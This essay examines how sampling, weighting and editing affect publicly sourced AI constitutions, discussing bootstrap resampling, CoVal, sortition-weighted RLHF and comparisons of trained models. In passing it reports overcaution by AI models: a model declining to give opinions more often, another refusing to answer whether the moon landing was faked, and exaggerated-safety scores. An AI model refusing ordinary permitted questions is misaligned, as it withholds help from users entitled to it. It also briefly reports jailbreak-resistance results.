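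Leaving out one group at a time shows which principles depend on a particular group's votes. In the earlier example about an AI system that remembers past conversations, leaving out the people over 60 raises support from 71.5% to 75%. With 140 votes, removing the same number of people at random would typically change support by about 1.3 points, so the 3.5-point change is unlikely to come from the smaller pool alone.

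This check is still needed when overall disagreement is low. Huang and colleagues calculated an index that is 0 when voters all agree or all disagree and 1 when the two sides are equal. The median was 0.25, which they interpret as low polarisation. *Quantifying and Mitigating Consensus Disparity in Social and Information Networks* (2025) shows that a consensus can depend heavily on one group's participation even when opinions differ little. Its models concern people who influence one another through a network, which Polis voters mostly don't. However, a fixed cut-off can create a similar dependence whenever a group's votes decide a close result.

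Organisers can also test weights by rerunning the selection with other target populations, characteristics or caps. They should recalculate the weights for each bootstrap draw, because the number of older participants, for example, will vary. In the example about memory, weighting by age cuts the statement's inclusion frequency from about 65% to 12%. Each figure is correct for its own procedure, so more draws cannot settle which one to use.

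Some researchers delete votes at random instead of redrawing them. *Egalitarianism in the rank aggregation problem* (2014) did this with 10% and 20% of the votes to see how much a consensus ranking would change. A bootstrap gave very similar estimates of the uncertainty.

### What a bootstrap cannot show

Every resample contains only people who took part. In the earlier example of a screening question, a statement had 80% support among participants but only 70% in the population, and the cut-off was 75%. If 1,000 participants vote on it, its inclusion frequency will be close to 100%, although it should have failed.

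Small groups cause a similar problem even when some of their members take part. If a pool contains three blind participants, a draw might include none of them, or the same person three times, but it cannot include a fourth person's opinion. If all three agree with a statement, every draw that includes any of them will make blind people's support look unanimous.

A bootstrap cannot produce statements that nobody wrote, but the original submissions can indicate whether many ideas are missing. If most ideas came from one person each, more participants would probably have added many new ones. If dozens of participants proposed the same few ideas, the list is probably closer to complete. Both inferences apply only to the kind of people who took part.

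The draws also keep everything else about the consultation the same, including which statements the software showed each participant and which submissions the moderators accepted. A repeat next year could change both, and it would follow other news about AI. A high inclusion frequency therefore shows only that a principle's inclusion depends little on which people from the same source took part. A principle that often drops out when only the draw changes will be at least as unstable when everything else changes too.

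### What researchers have tested so far

The votes from Anthropic's consultation are public, but nobody appears to have published a bootstrap of them or repeated the consultation with new participants. Anthropic also released the data from before it removed invalid participants and comments, so anyone could check how much the removals affected the list of rules.

A reanalysis could also test Huang and colleagues' assumption that their 21 starting statements were unlikely to have made a material difference. They reason that the final list had 275 statements and that mainly the first few voters would have been more likely to see the starting ones. Removing those 21 statements and rerunning the selection would show which ideas reached the rule set only through them, but not how they influenced what participants wrote.

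Huang and colleagues also mention that, instead of using a cut-off, they could have kept all the statements and used the more popular ones more often in training. A small change in a statement's support would then change its influence slightly, rather than adding or removing the statement.

*Beyond Preferences* used a bootstrap for ratings of finished principles. It drew 10,000 responses with replacement from its survey on individual principles and used them to calculate confidence intervals. The principles from the two constitutions did not differ significantly on six of seven qualities, such as clarity. Yet 41 of the 51 people who compared the complete constitutions personally preferred the same one. Counting shared principles may therefore miss differences that people notice when they read a whole list.

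#### CoVal

Hitzig and colleagues tested whether criteria from one group of people predict the choices of another. Their dataset, CoVal, comes from the roughly 1,000 participants in OpenAI's 2025 study. Participants ranked four answers to a prompt, then rated six prepared criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria.

After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, or 15.4 per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues say that an average of 16.7 participants rated and wrote the criteria. This must mean participants per prompt, because participants rated the criteria they wrote but not each other's. If all six prepared criteria remained for each prompt, the criteria averaged only about seven ratings each, and more than half had one.

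The full version of CoVal keeps all of these criteria, even when they conflict. For the shorter "core" version, a language model helped merge similar criteria and choose up to four compatible ones with the highest average ratings, and people reviewed the results. About 95% of prompts ended up with four criteria.

Many of these criteria could depend on a single person. For a prompt about universal basic income, one of the four core criteria is that the model should not imply that poorer people are lazy. It seems to come from a criterion that a participant wrote. If only one person thought of it, it would be missing from at least 37% of bootstrap draws. The scoring for the full version gives more weight to criteria with more ratings, but a criterion with 16 ratings counts only twice as much as one with a single rating and the same average.

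To test the criteria, Hitzig and colleagues brought back 685 of the original participants and recruited 297 new people from 31 countries. They used 140 of the prompts, with three answers to each. The first was the one the original participants had ranked highest. A language model had rewritten the second to follow some of the criteria, and the third to be clearer and more helpful in general. Returning participants saw only prompts they had worked on before.

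In both groups, and with both versions of the criteria, people preferred the answer with the higher CoVal score in a little over 60% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Hitzig and colleagues also compared the scores with the average ranking for each prompt, and found that the two agreed on the order of 75% of pairs for the full version and 76% for the core version. These figures are higher partly because averaging cancels out some individual differences.

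The criteria worked about as well for new people as for those who had helped write them, which is encouraging. But the new participants did not write their own criteria, so the study cannot show whether another thousand people would have produced a similar list. Quite different lists might predict choices equally well. The full and core versions ordered pairs of answers the same way about 90% of the time, even though the full version has nearly four times as many criteria.

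The study's confidence intervals also cover different kinds of uncertainty. For the win rates, Hitzig and colleagues accounted for each person making many related choices, much like redrawing whole participants. When they compared five OpenAI models using CoVal scores, they redrew conversations 1,000 times and left the criteria and ratings unchanged. Those intervals show how much the models' scores might vary with other prompts, but not with other participants. To measure variation between participants as well, the researchers would have to redraw the participants, recalculate the ratings, choose the core criteria again and rescore the models.

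#### Generative Social Choice

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish and colleagues (2023) also tested a finished list of statements on new people, though their topic was abortion rather than AI. They asked 100 US residents to describe their views in detail, and used a language model to write statements and predict how each participant would rate them. They wanted five statements that would each represent a fifth of the population.

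The researchers then asked 100 new people to rate how well each statement captured their view, on a scale from 0 to 6. They assigned 20 people to each statement in the way that gave the highest average rating. People rated their assigned statement 5.31 on average, and only one person rated it below 3. A simpler list, which the model had written in one step from the same responses, averaged 5.15, with three people giving ratings below 3.

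Both averages are too high, because Fish and colleagues used people's ratings to decide which statement to assign each person. They assigned statements the same way for both lists, so comparing the lists is fairer, but a difference of 0.16 points among 100 people could be due to chance. A second test also favoured Fish and colleagues' more elaborate method. They looked for groups of new participants who would all have been better represented by the same statement from the other list. The largest such group had five people when they tested their own list and nine when they tested the simpler one. A group of 20 would have shown that a list was not proportional.

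They also came closer than Hitzig and colleagues to rerunning the writing itself. They drew 50 random sets of 80 from the original 100 participants and had the model write a statement for each set that at least 20 people would rate highly. One attempt was enough for about half of the sets, but sometimes produced a poor statement. With up to four attempts, the model almost always succeeded. The model predicted these ratings, and the test measured how good the statements were, not whether they said the same thing.

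The model's output also varies between runs with the same participants. Anyone who resamples this kind of consultation should therefore first run it several times on the original pool to see how much the list changes from run to run.

The 100 new people only rated statements, and Fish and colleagues did not write a second list from their views. The original participants had taken a median of 26 minutes to describe their views. If the new participants had also described theirs, the researchers could have compared two lists from independent samples and had each group rate the other's list.

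## How much of the difference reaches the trained model

Most users encounter a rule set only through the answers of a model trained on it, so variation in the rules matters to them only if it changes those answers. The direct test would be to train two models on rule sets from independent participant pools, but nobody appears to have done this. Researchers have instead trained models on ratings from different people, or on lists of principles that differ for other reasons.

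### Training on a representative panel

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested whether a more representative pool of raters produces a different model. They used PRISM, a set of chatbot ratings that Kirk and colleagues had used to simulate different samples without training any models. Their data recorded which answer a person preferred in each of 57,750 pairs, with 1,394 people taking part.

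The panel was meant to represent US adults. Its members were drawn from PRISM's raters by sortition, the kind of lottery used to select citizens' assemblies. The panel had to match the population on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, with the share of each category within a tenth of its target. The largest panel that could meet these quotas had 145 members. The lottery makes the lowest chance of selection as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on, so that people in scarce categories aren't left out almost every time.

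Sana and colleagues also tried keeping all the raters and weighting each by their chance of being drawn. On average, this gives the same training objective as a panel. Let Lᵢ be rater i's average loss, a number that is high when the model favours answers the rater rejected, and let πᵢ be the rater's chance of being drawn. For a panel of k people, the average loss over all possible draws is

expected panel loss = (1/k) × sum over all raters of πᵢ × Lᵢ

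Suppose there are three raters, and a panel of two must include someone over 60. Only Ann is over 60, so the panel is Ann and Ben or Ann and Cal, each with a 50% chance. If Ann, Ben and Cal have losses of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6, the two panels have losses of 0.6 and 0.7, which average 0.65. The weights are 1 for Ann and 0.5 each for Ben and Cal, so the weighted loss is (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.3) / 2, which is also 0.65.

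The researchers trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters using direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Besides the panel and the weighted pool, they used all raters without weights and a sample of 230 people labelled in PRISM as representative of the United States.

They then compared the models on the 75 principles from Anthropic's public consultation. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, and each model answered all 3,000. GPT-5.2 also ranked the answers to each question five times, with the answers shuffled each time, which produced 15,000 rankings. In the table, an answer gets 4 points for first place and 0 for last, so the average is 2. The results are for the models with 8 billion parameters.

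| Training data | Raters | Pairs of answers | Average score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.459 (2.437–2.480) |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.118 (2.097–2.139) |
| All raters, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.006 (1.986–2.025) |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.930 (1.909–1.950) |
| No preference training | – | – | 1.488 (1.463–1.514) |

In direct comparisons, the panel's model beat the unweighted model trained on all raters 61.8% of the time (95% interval 60.2% to 63.4%). It beat the model trained on the US sample 57.6% of the time (56.1% to 59.2%). Weighting had a much smaller effect. The weighted model beat the unweighted one 52.0% of the time (50.6% to 53.4%).

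The order was the same for all three model sizes. The advantage of weighting grew from 0.038 points for the smallest models to 0.076 for the largest, but the panel's advantage over the unweighted pool rose from 0.49 to 0.56 points and then fell to 0.53.

### Whether representativeness explains the result

Sana and colleagues conclude that representative feedback brings a model closer to the values of a representative public, but representativeness was probably not the main reason for the panel's success. The weighted pool has the same objective as the panel on average, so it should have achieved most of the panel's gain if representativeness were the main reason. Weighting gained 0.076 points over the unweighted pool, while the panel gained 0.529, about seven times as much.

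The proof does not require the two models to be equally good. A model trained only on Ann's and Ben's preferences gets no information about Cal's, so it can end up quite different from one trained on all three. Sana and colleagues also drew only one panel, which might have been a lucky one, so their experiment cannot show how much the result varies between panels.

The panel's dataset was also much smaller, so training repeated it more often. Every model received 3,538 updates, which is two passes through the full dataset but about 20 through the panel's. The models trained on the panel and on the US sample changed more from their starting point than the others, so Sana and colleagues retrained both with fewer updates until the size of the change matched. The order of the models stayed the same. The size of the change alone therefore doesn't explain the order, but repetition still might,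 because the retrained panel model went through each pair about 12 times.

Even the small gain from weighting may have another cause. In the unweighted version, raters who supplied more pairs have more influence. The weighted version removes that effect, so some of the 0.076-point gain could come from this change rather than from demographic weighting. Testing a version that gives every rater equal influence, without demographic weights, would separate the two effects.

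The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest. Only 56 of its 145 members were in the US part of the study, and 27 were in the UK part. A British participant can have the same age, religion and education as an American but want different things from a chatbot. PRISM's US sample seems closer to the target population, but its model scored lower against a constitution that Americans wrote.

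Sana and colleagues applied six ranking methods, and the panel's model came first under all of them, so the result does not depend on how one counts the rankings. All six methods summarise the same judgments, however, so their agreement is not evidence that another panel would do as well. The intervals in the table come from resampling the 15,000 rankings individually, which makes them too narrow because the five rankings of a question usually agree closely. If the five always agreed, the intervals should be about 2.2 times as wide. The intervals for direct comparisons avoid this problem by resampling whole questions, but neither kind includes the chance variation from drawing a different panel or repeating the training.

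Using GPT-5.2 as the judge matters more for small differences than for large ones. GPT-5.2 preferred the longer of two answers 53.7% of the time, slightly more often than it preferred the weighted model over the unweighted one. This doesn't mean length explains the result, but human judges might not notice a two-point advantage.

The 75 principles used to compare the models come from a single consultation, and the models might rank differently on a list written by another thousand Americans. Sana and colleagues could test part of this without new participants by resampling the principles and ranking the models again each time.

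A stronger test would draw perhaps 20 panels by sortition and 20 groups of 145 people at random from the same raters, then train a model on each. If the random groups did as well as the panels, the quotas would not explain the gain. If the panels did better on average but varied a lot, organisers would know that a single representative panel can still give a poor result by chance.

### Ratings from contrasting groups

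For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five chatbot answers about gender-related topics. They then trained seven models on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and white or Black participants, keeping the amount of data equal and changing only whose ratings they used.

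GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models. Those trained on women's toxicity ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' emotional awareness ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by about 5 points, and training on white instead of Black participants' ratings raised it by a similar amount. All three differences were statistically significant. Which group's toxicity ratings were used made no significant difference to emotional awareness, and which group's emotional awareness ratings were used made no significant difference to toxicity.

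These comparisons replace one group entirely with another, which a new draw of participants would almost never do. If the effect is proportional, raising the share of women in a pool from 50% to 60% would reduce toxicity by only about 0.35 points. A skew in values could still have a larger effect, because demographics are poor predictors of people's priorities for AI.

How the researchers handled disagreement among raters mattered more than which group they asked. Compared with an untrained model, toxicity fell by 24.2 points when they kept every rating, 15.8 when they took a majority vote on each answer, and 3.9 when they used only answers on which all raters agreed. Keeping every rating leaves more examples to train on, which may explain some of the difference. But averaging the ratings, which leaves one label per answer as majority voting does, reduced toxicity by 22.9 points, so the amount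 of data probably doesn't explain all of it.

### The public's constitution and the developer's

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the 75 principles from Anthropic's public consultation and another on the company's own 58. Both models had the same pre-training data, human feedback on helpfulness, training prompts, settings and random seeds, so only the constitution differed.

The two lists share only about half their concepts, so they probably differ more than lists from two samples of the same public would. The comparison might therefore overstate how much a new sample would change the model, at least on the qualities that Huang and colleagues measured.

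The models hardly differed in general ability. The public model answered 72.3% of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, and the company's answered 72.4%. On a set of school mathematics problems, the public model scored 85.6% and the company's 85.2%. These results are reassuring for a developer who worries that public rules will damage a product, but neither test covers anything on which the two constitutions disagree.

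Huang and colleagues also used BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. The public model had a lower bias score in all nine categories. The gap was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public constitution's principle about people with disabilities. However, the researchers trained each model only once, so a chance difference in training could affect all nine results. Training several models on each constitution would show how much of the gap remains.

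A test based on US opinion polls found no measurable difference in which political groups the two models' answers resembled most, and both were closer to liberals. But the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of every group. Huang and colleagues believe this is because it declined to give an opinion more often than the other model, while real poll respondents decline less often. If they are right, principles in favour of impartiality made the model more reluctant to answer, which participants who voted for them may not have expected.

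Human raters also talked to both models and chose the answers they preferred, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. The two models were about equally helpful. The company's model scored 22 Elo points higher on harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 53% of the time, and the difference was only just statistically significant. The paper labels this score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, but the text suggests that raters slightly preferred the company's model.

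Huang and colleagues saw differences more easily when two of them read both constitutions and wrote prompts that seemed likely to draw different answers from the two models. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained at length why scientists consider it real, while the company's model refused to answer. Such examples show that the constitution can affect an answer, but not how often it does, because the researchers chose the prompts to bring out differences.

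### Training on a quarter of the principles

Losing some principles might not matter much if they overlap. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained one model on Anthropic's 58 principles and another on 15 of them. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and used the same 11,230 conversations.

The researchers chose the 15 principles by having a language model apply every principle to 300 pairs of answers and recording which answers it picked. Principles that usually led the model to pick the same answers are close to duplicates, so the researchers kept a smaller set that was less redundant and well connected to the rest. In a larger analysis, 185 principles from several sources fell into six groups.

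| Test | 58 principles | 15 principles | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.580 | 0.679 | 0.447 |
| Exaggerated safety (lower is better) | 0.420 | 0.390 | 0.560 |
| Resisting misuse | 0.700 | 0.688 | 0.493 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.660 | 0.663 | 0.658 |
| School mathematics | 0.492 | 0.484 | 0.460 |

The model trained on the shorter list did about as well on most tests as the one trained on the full list, but it scored 10 points higher on jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. That difference is large compared with the 13 points that training on all 58 principles had added. Models trained on different lists can therefore have the same general ability but differ in how easily people can misuse them.

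Kyrychenko and colleagues also tested how well the models followed each principle. For 300 prompts, another copy of Llama judged whether each trained model's answer followed the principle better than the starting model's. Averaged over all principles, it chose the answer from the model trained on the full list 45.5% of the time and the answer from the model trained on the short list 45.9% of the time, both below the 50% expected by chance. On a principle favouring caution with medical advice, which the short list leaves out, the full-list model scored 62.0% and the short-list model 63.3%. On a principle about universal equality, which is on both lists, the full-list model scored 28.7% and the short-list model 25.0%.

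Including or omitting a principle hardly affected these results. The other principles may already have covered what the short list left out. A less reassuring possibility is that neither model had learned the individual principles well, so changing the list made little difference. The judge was a fairly small model and may have applied some principles badly.

The 15 principles were also deliberately chosen to avoid redundancy. A new group of participants would not leave principles out so carefully, and might drop the only one on a topic.

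### Overlapping principles or insensitive tests

One plausible explanation for the small differences between models is that the principles overlap, so replacing some of them changes few training choices. Suppose each training comparison uses one principle at random, and a new pool replaces 9 of 75 principles. About 12% of comparisons then use a different principle. If the new principle picks the same answer as the old one 80% of the time, only about 2.4% of the training choices change.

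The other explanation is that the tests include few cases where a disputed principle matters. Suppose the rules omit a principle about disability that affects one conversation in 200. A test with 500 conversations would include two or three of these. Even if the model got all of them wrong, its overall score would fall by about half a percentage point, which is well within sampling error.

Testing every principle separately helps only if researchers also report the results separately. In Sana and colleagues' evaluation, 40 of the 3,000 questions test each principle. Losing every comparison on disability would lower a model's overall win rate by at most 1.3 percentage points, and the model could still rank first.

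*Beyond Preferences* shows that standard tests can miss much of the difference between two constitutions. Its researchers trained two copies of Mistral-7B, each on a different set of ten principles. One set came entirely from people's choices between pairs of answers. The other drew half its principles from people's reasons for such choices and half from PRISM participants' descriptions of how AI should behave. The models scored 62.1% and 62.4% on MMLU, and their accuracy and bias scores on BBQ were also nearly identical.

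The researchers then gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Harmful or violent suggestions appeared in 37% of answers from the model whose constitution came only from choices, compared with 11% for the other model. With 100 answers each, chance alone is very unlikely to produce a gap that large. The researchers classified the answers themselves, which leaves some room for bias. The two constitutions also differed much more than lists from two similar pools probably would, and each principle in a list of ten has more influence on training than one in a list of 75.

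Conflicts between principles can also reveal differences that don't show up in general questions. In *MedConstBench*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models different medical-ethics constitutions as instructions, without any training. The models responded to 400 general questions about medical ethics and 400 clinical dilemmas in which ethical principles conflict. Other models scored the answers from 0 to 2.

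With a constitution based on guidance from the World Health Organization, models' overall scores changed by an average of about 0.06 points in either direction on the general questions and about 0.13 on the dilemmas. One model, Llama-3-8B, rose from 1.70 to 1.72 on the general questions but fell from 1.57 to 1.25 on the dilemmas. A developer who tested it only on the general questions would have missed the drop. Instructions may affect a model differently from training, so these figures do not show how large the effect would be if a model were trained on the constitution.

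Both explanations are probably partly right. Many principles express values such as honesty and respect, so losing one of these principles should rarely matter. A loss is more likely to matter when only one principle covers a topic, and minorities may depend most on such principles. The most useful test prompts for a consultation would therefore concern the principles closest to the cut-off.

### The discretion of editors and developers

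Some differences between models come from the researchers rather than the participants. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had discretion in selecting and editing the statements. Several people worked independently to limit this discretion, but editors on the same team may share assumptions.

Even small changes in wording could matter. Kyrychenko and colleagues found that the odds of picking the answer people preferred were 27% higher with positively worded principles, such as one asking for the most reliable response, than with negatively worded ones. But after training, their models did better on negatively worded principles. The principles they compared also differed in content, so rewording a particular principle might have a smaller effect or none.

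Editors and developers must also decide what happens when principles conflict. Anthropic's consultation did not ask participants how to weigh principles against each other, and Huang and colleagues left those trade-offs to the model. At OpenAI, internal reviewers could set aside a change that participants supported. A larger or more representative pool would not make such decisions more predictable.

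Researchers could measure the editors' influence by giving two teams the same votes and training several models on each team's list, each with a different random seed. If models trained on different lists differed more than models trained on the same list, the extra difference would come from editing. The same experiment with two participant pools and one team of editors would show how much the choice of participants matters by comparison.
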